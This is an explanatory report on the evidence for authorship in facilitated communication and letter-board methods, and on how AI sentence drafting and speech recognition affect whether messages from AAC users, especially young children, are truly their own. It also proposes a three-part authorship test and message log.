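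The point about practice is also hard to reconcile with the messages themselves. People who use these methods are said to write about their memories and feelings, which a helper often could not know. In one pilot session, a Finnish child was asked why he did not type with everybody. He answered in two faultless sentences that not everyone could do it and that he wanted to be understood correctly. No child in that session could type his or her own birthday.

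### Counting the reviews, and the tests behind them

*Facilitated communication and authorship* (2014) gathered the published research for ISAAC, the International Society for Augmentative and Alternative Communication. It drew conclusions about authorship only from experiments, and found "unequivocal evidence for facilitator control". *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence*, by Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues, later screened 134 papers and kept 18, none of which tested authorship. Three analysed facilitated messages or interviews without first checking who had written them, and 15 were commentaries, all but one of them critical.

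The reviews are less independent of one another than they look. Ralf Schlosser, an AAC specialist at Northeastern University, led ISAAC's committee, served on ASHA's, and helped write the 2014 and 2018 reviews as well as the two on rapid prompting. The experiments deserve more weight because separate teams ran them in several countries and got much the same result.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how consistently controlled studies have failed to show that the disabled person writes the messages. Schlosser and Prabhu write that no well-controlled, peer-reviewed study has ever shown a disabled person controlling them. Faure, Legou and Gepner (2021), in *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication*, say that most, but not all, controlled studies failed to confirm the disabled person's authorship. They differ over which studies count as well controlled. Neither statement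 is grounds for trusting a message just because a skilled helper and a willing child produced it.

### Untested is different from failed

All of this evidence concerns the original method, in which the helper touches the speller. There is almost no published evidence on authorship for the rapid prompting method and Spelling to Communicate. Schlosser, Hemsley and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid prompting method and autism spectrum disorder*, found no study that met their criteria. The Transmitter reports that a new search found 5,856 studies mentioning rapid prompting or its variants, none of which adequately tested authorship.

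The second review, *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate* (Schlosser, Shane and colleagues, 2026), now seems to have been published. Drexel University's record dates it 17 July 2026 and lists entries for it in two citation indexes, but still labels it "forthcoming". The review calls for controlled trials and advises against starting or continuing to use the methods until such trials show that the methods work.

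In 2018, a journal was about to publish a message-passing study when the mother who had acted as her son's helper withdrew her consent. She had told other people she was taking part, and because the study had shrunk to a single case, they could have identified her. The study's abstract, which is still online, describes blinded and unblinded tests and reports no sign of authentic communication, but a single withdrawn case is weak evidence either way.

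So it would be wrong to say that the letter-board methods have failed controlled tests. Schlosser and Prabhu point out that a review that finds no eligible studies does not show that a method has no effect. ASHA's statement on rapid prompting is less careful, because it refers to "emerging scientific evidence" that the instructor is the author but also reports that no study had tested authorship.

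It would be just as wrong to judge the newer methods without considering the record of facilitated communication. *Empty Reviews are not Context-Free*, another article from the critics' website, argues that the record of a closely related method should move people from neutrality to caution and then to refusal. The strength of that argument depends on how similar the methods are. In the newer methods, the helper doesn't touch the speller's hand, which removes one route for cues. But she still holds the board, prompts, and often announces which letter she thinks the finger touched. She usually also has some idea of the expected answer. A test takes perhaps half an hour, and the methods have been in use for more than two decades, so it is fair to expect their promoters to have produced one.

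### What the eye-tracking study can show

The best evidence on the other side comes from Jaswal and colleagues. A centre that teaches letter-board spelling identified ten skilled users, and nine gave usable data. They were autistic, aged 14 to 26, and had at least two years' experience. None could answer open-ended questions in speech. Each wore glasses that recorded where they were looking. An assistant they all knew read aloud a text about either the corpse flower or the Polynesian discovery of Hawaii. She asked 24 questions and held up the board while they spelled their answers, without touching them.

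Within a correctly spelled word, the participants typically reached the next letter in just under a second, and 94% of their letters fitted the word. On average, they looked at 71% of the correct letters before pointing to them, usually about half a second ahead, though individuals ranged from 32% to 99%. They slowed down before a new word. They were quicker with common pairs of letters such as "nt" than with rare ones such as "tn", as practised typists are.

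Jaswal and colleagues argue that cueing could hardly produce this pattern. The assistant would have to signal one letter out of 26, and the participant would have to notice, interpret and act on the signal, all within a second and sometimes for more than 20 letters in a row. This is a strong argument against the idea that the assistant gives a crude signal for each letter.

The study's design is weaker against other kinds of influence. Because the assistant was holding the board, the linguist Katharine Beals asked whether participants were looking at letters or the letters were moving into their line of sight. Schlosser and Prabhu add that a single cue might direct both the eyes and the finger. The assistant had also read the text and asked the questions, so she knew many of the answers and could imagine the rest. She was a fluent speller, so if she was supplying the words, the pauses between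 words and the faster selection of common letter pairs might reflect her spelling as much as the participants'. A participant who knows how a word is spelled might also need a cue only for its beginning. Nobody has shown that any of this happened, but the design cannot rule it out.

In an earlier study, Andrew Grayson and colleagues tracked the eyes of a man who typed with physical support, and found that he looked at letters before typing them more often than chance would predict. Jaswal and colleagues built on that result. But Saloviita and colleagues point out that the same man had failed message-passing tasks. Looking at the right letter shows that the person typing is taking part, but someone else may still have chosen the word.

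One experiment could address most objections from both sides. The participants would wear the same glasses and have the same sort of lesson, but the board would be on a fixed stand. A second person would read the text and ask the questions while the assistant was out of earshot, and the assistant would then return to help with the answers. Quick, correct answers under those conditions would leave critics few grounds for objection.

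Jaswal and colleagues do not claim that every nonspeaking autistic person can learn to spell this way. They acknowledge that the assistant sometimes redirected participants or said a word before they had finished spelling it, and compare this to the way speakers complete each other's sentences. AAC users do often build messages with a partner through co-construction, in which the partner offers guesses that the user accepts, corrects or rejects. But the user must be able to reject a guess by some means the partner does not control, and someone who can spell only on a board that the partner holds may not have one.

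### Other evidence, and people who become independent

Jaswal told The Transmitter that the new review's criteria were too narrow and biased because they excluded eye-tracking and analyses of movement and style, which are standard methods in neighbouring fields. He is right that the criteria determine in advance which evidence counts. The reviewers answer that they were asking who chose the content, and that only an experiment that controls what the helper knows can show this.

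*Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* found traces of both the user's and the helper's language in facilitated writing. This is evidence against the most sceptical view, that the user contributes nothing. But the analysis could not separate their contributions sentence by sentence, and the paper reports that its results do not reveal where the content came from. In a message about pain or medication, the content matters more than the style. Faure and colleagues measured movement in a single case. Such measurements may show who starts or drives a movement, but they do not show where the content came from either.

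David Amaral, a psychiatry professor at the University of California, Davis, thinks the debate has become too dogmatic. He told The Transmitter that some autistic people may benefit from facilitated methods, particularly those who go on to spell independently, and that researchers should use several methods to identify them. Unlike those who object to testing, he calls message passing "a very reasonable strategy" and wants samples large enough to show for whom facilitated methods work.

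The evidence does not exclude such a group. One of the Finnish boys began to read and write a little on his own after about a year of facilitation, but Saloviita and colleagues say they cannot tell what part the method played. He might have learned from seeing so much print, from ordinary teaching, or from getting older. ASHA found no rigorous research in which either kind of method had led to independent communication. Even when someone does learn to communicate independently, that does not show who wrote the earlier messages.

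Nobody disputes that people who type independently write their own messages. Both of ASHA's statements explicitly exclude independent typing, and a person who types without anyone touching them, prompting them or holding the board needs no special proof of authorship. Schlosser and Prabhu see no good reason for a helper to hold the board, since a stand can keep it at eye level. For a child who already spells on a held board, moving it to a stand is an obvious first step, as long as the helper also stops prompting.

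### Harm, and what the professional bodies advise

The most serious harm has come from accusations of sexual abuse against parents and others, which helpers have typed while holding a child's hand. ISAAC reports that helpers had influenced the overwhelming majority of the messages in one review of such allegations, and that evidence in court counted against many of them. Discrediting a message does not establish whether abuse took place, because the child has still not had a way to say.

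Facilitated messages can also be mistaken for consent. Schlosser and Prabhu recount a case in which a helper had sex with a disabled man, relying on messages typed with her help as his agreement. A court treated it as rape. Typed messages probably influence less dramatic decisions far more often. Wheeler and colleagues pointed out in 1993 that typed requests could change where people lived and which medicines they took.

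Facilitation also takes up time and money that could go to AAC the child can operate herself. This loss is easy to overlook because a family that believes their daughter is writing essays has little reason to ask for a symbol board. The adults around the two Finnish children who could write alone preferred the longer, faster sentences that came with a helper.

ASHA's *Facilitated Communication*, also from 2018, calls the original method discredited and says that nobody should use it. The companion statement says that ASHA does not recommend rapid prompting, because it lacks scientific validity and makes people dependent on prompts, and applies the same advice to Spelling to Communicate. Neither statement allows professionals to assume that the messages are the disabled person's own. ISAAC's 2014 statement on the original method acknowledges that many people report great benefits and others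 report harm, but it treats these anecdotes as inconclusive and rejects the method because of the controlled studies. It also rules out using the method for important life decisions.

The National Autism Center (2026), a US organisation, took a similar position on all three methods. It advises families to ask whether the supporting research includes blinded tests and whether the child is learning to hold and operate the system herself.

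The Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN) opposes ASHA's statements, calling them disrespectful and dehumanising. It says that ASHA did not work with self-advocates to write them, and fears that they will deprive nonspeaking people of their right to communicate. Schlosser and Prabhu answer that nobody loses a voice if the words were always the helper's. That answer is persuasive for the original method, but nobody has tested whether the words are the helper's in the newer ones. ASAN is also right that a rule about a method can be wrong about a particular person. Schlosser and Prabhu themselves want authorship tested in every individual case before anyone adopts such a method. They add that professionals should consult the autistic person about it through a means that the helper does not control, such as a yes/no signal.

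## Testing authorship when AI drafts a child's words

A language model in a speech-generating device can end up doing what the helper does in facilitated communication. It supplies words, the device speaks them in the child's voice, and listeners assume they are hers. But staff can switch a model off, record everything it adds, and run it with no child in the room, none of which they could do with a helper. That makes authorship easier to test, provided the team knows what information the model uses.

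### Where the words come from

Word prediction adds the least to a child's writing because it suggests one word at a time. People who cannot yet read can get similar help with symbols. *Predictive Authoring for Brazilian Portuguese Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (2023), for example, is about software that suggests the next picture card in a sentence.

With expansion, the user supplies a few words, symbols or initials and the model writes the sentence. *Integrating AI-Enhanced AAC into the IEP*, an article for practitioners, gives the example of Maria, a ninth-grader who uses her eyes to build two- or three-word sentences. With AI on her device, she could choose from suggested sentences after a few selections. Valencia, Cave and colleagues (2023), in *The less I type, the better*, observe that such tools may fundamentally change an AAC user's task from typing phrases to prompting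 a model and selecting from its output.

A device can also listen to the conversation partner and draft replies, which some AAC users want. In *Spurring innovation in AAC technology through collaborative dreaming and needs finding*, Lorah, MacNeil and colleagues interviewed 13 adults with developmental disabilities. One imagined a device that would hear a question about favourite baseball teams and immediately show a choice of teams. That user would still pick the team, but if a device drafts the whole reply, the user only decides whether to accept it.

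Finally, the model may draw on stored facts about the user. *SocializeChat* (2025) describes a tool that suggests replies from a person's recorded memories. Sixteen older Mandarin speakers with speech impairments tried it, and most felt the suggestions matched their thoughts well. All understood language normally, so they could judge the match. They could also say what belonged in their records, whereas a parent or teacher would probably write a young child's records.

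Adults can use AI to set up a child's device, so the device may contain an AI's choice of words even if it never drafts a sentence. Zastudil, Holyfield and colleagues (2025), in *Helping or Homogenizing?*, asked 16 trainee speech-language pathologists to prepare displays for hypothetical children. Each display was a photograph with areas that speak a word or phrase when touched, so a child could select only the words someone had put on it. The trainees made two displays with ordinary software and two with a tool that suggested vocabulary. They kept 118 of the tool's 178 suggestions, some after editing. With the tool, they worked faster and felt more confident, but their displays became more alike, and the share of vocabulary about the people, activities and social interactions in the scene fell from 96% to 85%.

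### The comparison with facilitated communication

Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Communication Aids and the Challenge of Authentic Authorship*, argue that some of these uses resemble facilitated communication. They reason by casuistry, a method in ethics that judges a new case by comparing it with a settled one. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In controlled tests of facilitated communication, the words came overwhelmingly from the facilitator, although listeners credited the disabled person.
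2. What made this wrong was that people appeared to say things whose content came from somebody else.
3. A language model can likewise produce messages from prompts that another person or the device supplies, whether or not anyone intends it.
4. The device speaks these messages as the user's own, so listeners credit the user.
5. Such uses therefore resemble facilitated communication in the respect that mattered, and call for similar caution.

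Two simulations with ChatGPT support the third premise. In the first, Griffiths and colleagues typed in a partner's small talk about rain and a Friday night out. The chatbot's replies could have passed for good conversation, but nothing in them came from an AAC user. In the second, they gave it a short profile of a woman from the English town of Mansfield who likes Marvel comics and Manchester City football club, and asked it to speak for her. It praised Mansfield as a place to live, though the profile said only that she lived there. Griffiths and colleagues add that whoever writes such a profile may be wrong about the person.

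The first premise is solid for the original method. Griffiths and colleagues extend it to the largely untested letter-board methods, but their argument does not need that extension. The third premise rests on a general-purpose chatbot and an imaginary user, which is enough to show that a device could work this way but not how often real products do. Griffiths and colleagues distinguish a user who understands a draft and consciously chooses it from one who does not understand what the device is producing, and they do not conclude that every device with a language model would become "techno-FC".

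### How far the comparison holds

Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that recent work on co-construction, in which partners help build a message, puts less emphasis on who contributed what. If Nell's mother is allowed to ask "Do you mean Grandma's dog?", it is fair to ask why a tablet shouldn't be allowed to make the same guess.

An example that Griffiths and colleagues adapt from earlier research suggests an answer. A therapist and a child are talking about a photograph. The therapist asks how the child felt that day, and the child selects "nervous". The therapist asks who else is in the story and points to someone in the picture, and the child selects "Mom". The therapist contributes a lot, but she does so by asking questions in her own voice, so anyone listening can tell which words the child chose. A generated draft merges both contributions into one first-person sentence. Griffiths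 and colleagues think a language model could never manage this level of co-construction. That is probably too strong, since a tablet could also ask "Who was sad?" and leave the answer to Nell instead of announcing who was sad.

The user's power to reject a draft is a better reply to the argument. A child who can press "no" on her tablet without help has a veto that people using facilitated communication often lacked, but it protects her only if she understands the draft and can reject it without much effort. Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues point out in *I, Robot?* (2026) that rejecting or editing a suggestion often takes much more effort than accepting it. Time pressure also matters. In *Why So Serious?* (2024), five AAC users tried interfaces for making jokes during a conversation and were willing to give up some control over their words to get the joke in on time.

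A user may accept an AI draft because it is exactly what she meant, or because it is close enough and people are waiting. Adults can decide for themselves when close enough will do. But a school that treats a child's sentence as evidence of what happened to her, or of what she has learned, needs to know whether it is exactly what she meant.

AAC users complain that people doubt their authorship without good reason. Zisk and Niemeijer (2025), in *Let's Look Before We Leap*, a handout from the AAC company AssistiveWare, separate two problems: a model's words may not match what the user meant, or listeners may presume that the words are not the user's, as many already do with AAC. One person whom Lorah and colleagues interviewed wondered whether using even a spelling and grammar checker would make people respect AAC users' intelligence less. Comparing AAC devices to a discredited method could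 worsen this prejudice. That is a good reason to present any test as a test of the tool, and not to test people who plainly compose and check their own messages.

Critics of AI drafts should also consider the help pupils get now. *Reframing Writing Instruction for AAC Users*, another practitioners' article, describes pupils who choose from a few options that adults have prepared. The adults largely construct the resulting text, yet nobody calls it cheating. A session run by Closing The Gap (2025), an assistive technology organisation, proposed that built-in AI could make AAC users "true co-authors", because aides and parents often shape what they say. A school can test whether AI drafts come any closer to the pupil's own meaning, and it can test the aide's help in the same way.

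The comparison with facilitated communication therefore fits best when the device speaks without confirmation or the child cannot tell a right draft from a wrong one. It fits poorly when a literate adult reads every suggestion. Nell is six and cannot yet read, so her team should assume the comparison applies to her until a test shows otherwise.

### What AAC users report

*I, Robot?* gives the most detailed account of using such a system. Its lead author, Tobias Weinberg, lost his speech as a teenager. He types on his phone and usually shows people the screen. Over seven months he logged 19,764 of his messages, and he and his colleagues trained a model on most of them. He then used its suggestions for three months in 2025 and kept a diary.

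He accepted suggestions in only 153 of 6,564 messages, or about 2%. Most often he took a single word, though one accepted suggestion was 55 words long. He felt in control of how the app represented him, rating this 3.9 out of 5 on average. But the diary also shows that it can be hard to tell whose idea a sentence was. While he was describing another researcher's study, the model completed his sentence with an accurate detail about the study's method. He accepted it, although he had not intended to say it.

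The model also pushed conversations towards familiar subjects and vocabulary, and sometimes brought up his religious background where it was irrelevant. When he was helping a friend fix computer code, its suggestions were wrong or irrelevant in 66 of 68 messages. Because his messages were logged for training, he avoided swearing and dark jokes that he did not want the model to learn. The team then filtered out more such messages before training, so the model reproduced a politer version of him. Friends who read his screen saw suggestions he had not accepted and mistook them for his words. One said he was "always thinking if you or AI is talking to me".

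Weinberg is a literate adult who types on a full keyboard and helped build the app. He and his colleagues say their conclusions assume users who can review suggestions and accept them selectively. His 2% figure therefore does not predict how often a child would accept drafts. A child who composes slowly has more reason to accept them, and one who also reads poorly is less able to check them.

Other studies gathered more people's opinions in less depth. For *Use of artificial intelligence (AI) in augmentative and alternative communication (AAC)*, Griffiths, Slaughter and Waller (2024) held a workshop at a UK national conference, where members of the AAC community discussed using AI to speed up communication and to generate new language. Participants saw many benefits but worried about bias and wanted assurance that AI output was authentically the user's own. They broadly supported a code of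 practice but did not settle what it should contain. People who attend such a conference are probably better informed than most families, and a group discussion cannot show how common each view is.

Authorship also involves how a message sounds. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (Weinberg, Hong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 53 AAC users in eight countries and interviewed six. It distinguishes a person's wording from the sound of the voice, including accent and rhythm. Most respondents found their current voice adequate for its purpose, but non-binary, transgender and non-US-born respondents rated theirs lower on how well it fitted their identity. Weinberg had spent a long time refining a synthetic voice with an Argentine accent, but after the supplier updated its model, the accent began to shift mid-sentence. A child's device could therefore misrepresent her through its voice even when it speaks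 exactly the words she chose.

Almost none of this evidence comes from children. The diary, the interviews, the voice survey and the trial of *SocializeChat* all involved adults, and only one of the 13 people whom Lorah and colleagues interviewed had an intellectual disability. The trainees in Zastudil and colleagues' study worked from written descriptions of children. *The Use of a Visual Scene Display for the Acquisition of Manding* did involve young autistic children, who made more requests with a personalised picture display and an adult's prompts. But the paper describes this as an early step towards AI-supported AAC, and requesting something from a picture is very different from judging a generated sentence.

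### Adult sentences for a child who is learning to talk

Sentence generators suit people who already know what they want to say, and a young child may not. Griffiths and colleagues write that children who are new to AAC need time within a conversation to compose a message, and longer periods of experience in which to work out what they think. A generator saves some of the composing time but can also cut out the longer process of forming a view. If a teacher asks Nell about the school trip and the tablet offers "I loved the penguins", she may accept that opinion before she has formed her own.

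AI-drafted sentences are unlikely to sound like a child's. *Can Large Language Models (LLMs) Describe Pictures Like Children?* (2025) notes that these models learn mostly from adult language. Griffiths and colleagues add that most of the models' training text is written language produced by non-disabled people.

Adults usually help children form fuller sentences by recasting, or repeating what the child said in a more complete form. If Nell selects GRANDMA, DOG, SAD, her mother might say, "Oh, is Grandma's dog sad?" Nell hears a well-formed sentence and can shake her head if her mother guessed wrong. When the tablet says "Grandma is sad because her dog died", Nell still hears good grammar, but the sentence is presented as her own and is already complete, so her mother has nothing to recast.

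Fluent output can also mislead the people who plan Nell's teaching. A teacher who hears a clause beginning with "because" may think Nell has learned to explain causes, and set her next goals too high. Staff should base language goals on the words and combinations she selects herself.

Zisk and Niemeijer compare AI drafting to a calculator, which does the mathematics but still requires some mathematical knowledge to use well. Checking a draft takes vocabulary, grammar and reading, which schools do not teach consistently to AAC users. Accepting unchecked drafts gives a child little practice in any of these skills. They think the main beneficiaries will be fully literate people with significant motor disabilities, who find it easier to check a sentence than to type it. They also think expert users have the right to weigh the drawbacks for themselves.

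None of the studies described here compared children's language development with and without sentence generation, so the size of the risk is unknown. The risk also depends on what the AI does. *Implementation of a Generative AI-Powered Digital Interactive Platform for Clinical Language Therapy* tested software that used AI to prompt children with language delay or autism to produce language themselves. Children who used it for more than 15 hours later produced more words and longer utterances, though the study had no comparison group, so ordinary development or other teaching could explain the improvement. A sentence generator could allow the same practice by speaking the child's own symbols first and offering a fuller version only after her partner has had a chance to respond.

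### A proposed test in three parts

No school has yet tried the protocol proposed below. It adapts the message-passing test used for facilitated communication. In that test, hiding the answer from the helper was enough, because the messages were then obviously wrong. A language model that lacks the information can still write a sensible sentence about something else, so the protocol also measures how convincing the tool's messages are when they have no human author, and whether the child can catch the tool's mistakes.

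**Part one: a hidden picture.** The team prepares sets of four pictures that Nell can describe with symbols she knows. The pictures in a set should differ in ways that a draft might confuse, such as a girl feeding a dog, a girl washing a dog, a boy feeding a dog and a boy washing a dog. Each trial then goes like this:

1. A tester picks one of the four at random, shows it to Nell where neither her partner nor the tablet's camera can see it, and leaves.
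2. The tablet drafts from Nell's selections alone. Staff have already cleared its history and turned off its camera, its microphone and any stored profile.
3. Nell composes her message and accepts or rejects drafts without help.
4. Her partner hears the final message and chooses one of the four pictures.

To test replies drafted from speech, the microphone stays on, but only the partner speaks.

If Nell's messages carried no information about the pictures, her partner would be right in about five of 20 trials by luck, and the probability of nine or more right answers would be about 0.04. Because the tester chooses at random, neither Nell's fondness for one picture nor the model's tendency to mention certain things can raise the expected score. The team must fix the number of trials in advance. If it runs the test four times and reports only the best result, the chance of passing by luck rises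 to about 15%.

A score of nine out of 20 shows that some information is getting from Nell to her partner, but not that the tablet is reliable, since her partner still misunderstood 11 messages. To find out what the AI contributes, the team should run another 20 trials in which the tablet speaks only her symbols. If her partner gets 14 right without the AI and nine with it, the drafts are probably losing information that her symbols conveyed. Testers should also count invented details, because a draft can lead the partner to the right picture and still include something Nell never mentioned, such as the mud in "The girl is washing the dog because he rolled in mud."

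**Part two** tests what the tablet writes when there is no author. Software picks symbols at random from Nell's vocabulary pages, as many at a time as she usually selects, and the tablet turns them into sentences. People who know her well then judge whether each of 40 messages is hers. A coin toss decides whether each one is a real message of hers that they have not heard before or one made from random symbols. A judge who cannot tell the difference has about a 4% chance of getting 26 or more right. To test replies drafted from a partner's speech, the software can choose at random among the offered replies while someone holds a conversation with it.

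If the judges cannot pick out Nell's messages, a sensible-sounding sentence is not evidence that she wrote it. The team also learns nothing from the result about what Nell can do. Griffiths and colleagues simulated an extreme case of this problem, in which the chatbot kept small talk going without any selections.

In the third part of the test, Nell hears 40 drafts about things she has just seen or done, such as what she had for lunch. Half are true, and the others each contain one error, such as the wrong person, the wrong time or a missing "not". The tablet plays them in random order, the adult beside her does not know which are true, and Nell accepts or rejects each in her usual way. For serious subjects, the drafts can be about a character in a picture story, so that nobody attributes a false report of pain to her.

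| Child | True drafts accepted | False drafts accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 23 of 40 |
| B | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 36 of 40 |

Both children accept 90% of the true drafts, but child A also accepts most of the false ones. If she had accepted the same number of drafts at random, she would still have favoured true drafts by at least this much about one time in five. For child B, the chance is less than one in a million. Child B's veto works, at least for this kind of sentence, but accepting two false drafts in 20 would still be too many for reports of pain.

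A child may pass one part and fail another. If Nell conveys the pictures well with her own symbols but accepts false drafts, the tablet should speak her symbols instead of the drafted sentences. If she reliably rejects false drafts but struggles to convey the pictures, she may be able to choose between sentences even though she can't yet supply enough symbols for a good one. The team could then try offering her several different drafts, always with a "none of these" option.

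### Consent and tiredness

Nell should agree to the test through something the AI doesn't control, such as her yes and no signals, and she needs an equally simple way to stop. Her parents' permission does not replace her agreement. The tester can truthfully tell her that the tablet sometimes gets things wrong and that the adults want her help to find out when. An adult AAC user could help plan the sessions and spot anything demeaning in them. An AAC user on Lorah and colleagues' team led most of their interviews. If Nell refuses, she has not failed the test, but the team lacks the evidence it would need to let the AI draft for her.

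It is fair to warn her about mistakes, but the warning probably makes her more alert than she would be in a busy classroom, so part three shows her at her best. The team can repeat a few trials with a classmate waiting for her answer. The classmate must know that it is a test, or a false draft could deceive them.

Part one can take a long time. At two symbols a minute, a three-symbol message takes 90 seconds, so composing messages for 40 trials takes an hour, plus the time to look at pictures and hear drafts. At five trials a day, this would take eight days. If Nell accepts more false drafts late in a session, staff will know when to turn sentence generation off.

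### What a failed test leaves open

A low score in part one may mean that Nell did not know the symbols, found the pictures dull or did not realise that her partner could not see them. Comparing her score with the trials that don't use AI helps to check for these problems. If she fails those trials as well, the team should first try familiar objects and more practice. A low score can also be due to chance. Even if Nell's partner would understand 40% of her messages in the long run, which is well above guessing, she would still score below nine in about six tests out of ten.

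If Nell fails the test, the team cannot yet credit her with the sentences this tool drafts. Failure does not show that she has nothing to say or understands little, and it is no reason to take away her device. The team should turn off the drafts, keep her symbols, board and gestures available, and test again once she has learned more language or the tool has changed.

Passing a test that involves describing pictures does not prove that a child can check a drafted sentence about her feelings or about last week, so the team should test each kind of message it wants to use drafts for.

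### Recording who supplied which words

Tests happen on a few days, while the tablet speaks for Nell every day. A log lets the team check whether her ordinary messages resemble the ones she produced in the test. It should keep her contribution separate from everyone else's:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Her selections, in order | GRANDMA, DOG, SAD |
| What else the model received | Her teacher's question; a profile that her mother wrote |
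| Every draft, including rejected ones | "Grandma's dog is sad"; "Grandma is sad because her dog died" |
| Her response and its timing | Accepted the second draft before it had finished playing |
| Changes before the device spoke | None |
| Help from an adult | Her teacher held the tablet |
| Version of the model and settings | The supplier's version number; sentence drafts on |

The timing in this example is a warning, because Nell accepted the sentence before she had heard how it ended.

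For each message with an accepted suggestion, Weinberg's app stored the total number of words offered and accepted, but not the length of each suggestion. The totals were enough to calculate how much the model contributed overall, but not to trace a particular claim to its source, which a school also needs to do.

Counting the words a model supplied can give a misleading picture of authorship. In "Grandma is sad because her dog died", the model supplied four of the seven words. "Is" only makes the sentence grammatical, but "died" adds the claim that the dog is dead, and "because" makes that the reason Grandma is sad. Staff reviewing a sample of messages should therefore list the claims in each one and mark which the child selected, which she confirmed in some other way and which came only from the model.

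The log is mainly for Nell, her family and her team. Showing every listener which words came from AI might prevent some misunderstandings, but it would also raise the doubts that AAC users complain about. For most conversations, it is enough that her regular partners know the tablet drafts sentences and ask her when something important depends on a drafted sentence. Weinberg's self-censorship is a reason to let Nell talk with the log switched off. The school also has to protect the private speech that the log holds.

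Frisch and colleagues propose several measures of AI in AAC that a school could combine with the log. One uses software that recognises paraphrases to compare the meaning of the output with what the user intended. This is fairer than requiring identical words, but somebody has to know the intention first, and the software might rate "my leg hurts" and "I hurt my leg" as nearly the same. Another is the correction rate, or how often users edit or replace what the AI offers. A low rate could mean that the drafts are good or that the child accepts everything, and part three of the test helps to distinguish the two. A third is whether the message achieved its purpose, such as whether Nell got the book she asked for.

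They also suggest asking AAC users to compose messages they expect the system to handle badly. Nell might try a cousin's unusual name or a joke that makes no sense. If the tablet keeps turning the joke into something reasonable, she cannot use it to be silly, and being silly matters to a six-year-old.

For longer studies, Frisch and colleagues recommend diaries, interviews with communication partners, and having users review their own logs to rate each message's accuracy and how much control they kept. Nell can't fill in a rating scale, but her teacher could replay three messages at the end of the day and ask about each using the yes and no on her board. Some of the three should be messages she never sent, because if she says yes to those too, she isn't really reviewing the messages.

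## Testing speech recognition, captions, image descriptions and simplified text

Tools for speech recognition, captioning, image description and text simplification all work from an original, such as a spoken sentence, a lesson, a picture or a page. A tester can compare the output with the original and count the differences, but the learner usually has only one of the two.

### How a recogniser chooses words

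Older speech recognisers had separate components for identifying sounds, turning sounds into letters and predicting which words go together. A single model now does all three jobs after training on years' worth of recordings and transcripts, as *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) explains. It outputs the words that best fit both the sound and the usual patterns of the language. When the sound is unclear, the model relies more on those patterns, so its output can be grammatical but wrong. In an example from *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025), a man with severely impaired speech read out "The misguided souls have lost their way" and the transcript was "The soldiers have lost."

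The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate. Testers line up the transcript with what the person said, count the differences and calculate:

word error rate = (substituted words + deleted words + inserted words) ÷ words actually spoken

The word error rate can exceed 100%, because a recogniser can insert any number of extra words. One model that Alsayegh and Masood tested produced about 4,000 words for an eight-word sentence, a rate of roughly 50,000%. They capped the rate for each sentence at 100% so that such cases would not dominate the average.

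A transcript with a lower word error rate is not always better. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) compares two transcripts of the question "how do you spell exercise". The first, "how do you feel exercise", has one wrong word in five, an error rate of 20%. The second, "how to spell exercise", has two errors, a substitution and a deletion, which makes 40%, but a reader could still understand and answer the question.

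For typical speech, the best recognisers have error rates of about 2% when people read aloud and 5–12% when they talk spontaneously. In 2005, the best systems had error rates of 20–30%.

### Whose speech produces the most errors

Dysarthria is slurred, slow or imprecise speech caused by poor control of the speech muscles. It affects up to 78% of children with cerebral palsy, according to *Voice-Controlled Scratch for Children with (Motor) Disabilities* (2026). In September 2025, Alsayegh and Masood tested eight commercial services on 732 recorded sentences from eight people with dysarthria.

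| Severity of dysarthria | Word error rate, best to worst service | Sentences with no errors | Sentences at 100% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.9–7.6% | 87% | 0.6% |
| Moderate | 18–32% | 43% | 5% |
| Severe | 52–69% | 10% | 28% |

A person with mild dysarthria could probably use most of these services. For a person with severe dysarthria, the average of about 60% describes few sentences well, because many were transcribed either perfectly or completely wrong. It is also hard to predict an individual's results from the label "severe", since one speaker with severe dysarthria averaged 49% across the services and another averaged 78%.

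These recordings came from headset microphones, so they are easier to transcribe than classroom speech. Alsayegh and Masood also left out utterances of one or two words, so their results don't show whether a recogniser would catch "stop". Newer models have appeared since, but adding instructions or details about the speaker to the prompt does not reliably make them more accurate. A short instruction to transcribe the English exactly lowered GPT-4o's error rate on severe dysarthria from 60% to about 55%, mainly by stopping it from writing in other languages. The same instruction did not help Google's Gemini models. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) tested two models with correct and incorrect clinical descriptions of the speaker. One did equally well with either, and the other did slightly better with the correct description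 in two of the conditions.

Young children's speech is hard to recognise because their voices are higher, their pronunciation varies and most training recordings come from adults. The Learning Agency's *Closing the Child Speech Recognition Gap* reports that the best models have error rates as low as 5% for adults in everyday settings but 11–18% for children. In *KIRA* (2026), seven off-the-shelf models had error rates between 14% and 38% on one set of children's recordings, and training on similar recordings brought the best of them down to 9%. Error rates can be far higher for preschoolers. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) reports rates of 21–111% for children recorded at home, with the youngest at the upper end. Language also affects accuracy. *Arabic Little STT* (2025) found a 66% error rate for Arabic-speaking children, using a model with a 16%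 error rate on an adult benchmark.

Recording conditions and the speaking task can affect accuracy as much as the choice of model. *Transcribing Children's Speech* (Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on Dutch children. The best had an error rate of 5.5% on clean recordings of children aged 7 to 11, and 70% on noisy recordings of third-graders still learning to read. The third-graders mostly read single words and often misread them, so noise explains only part of the difference. A supplier could quote the 5.5% figure accurately and still mislead a school whose pupils are more like the second group.

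Error rates vary similarly among deaf speakers, so an average would not describe individual speakers well. In *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (2026), Amazon's Alexa made no errors for half of the deaf participants who used their natural voices. It understood nothing from two of them, and the rest had error rates of up to 31%.

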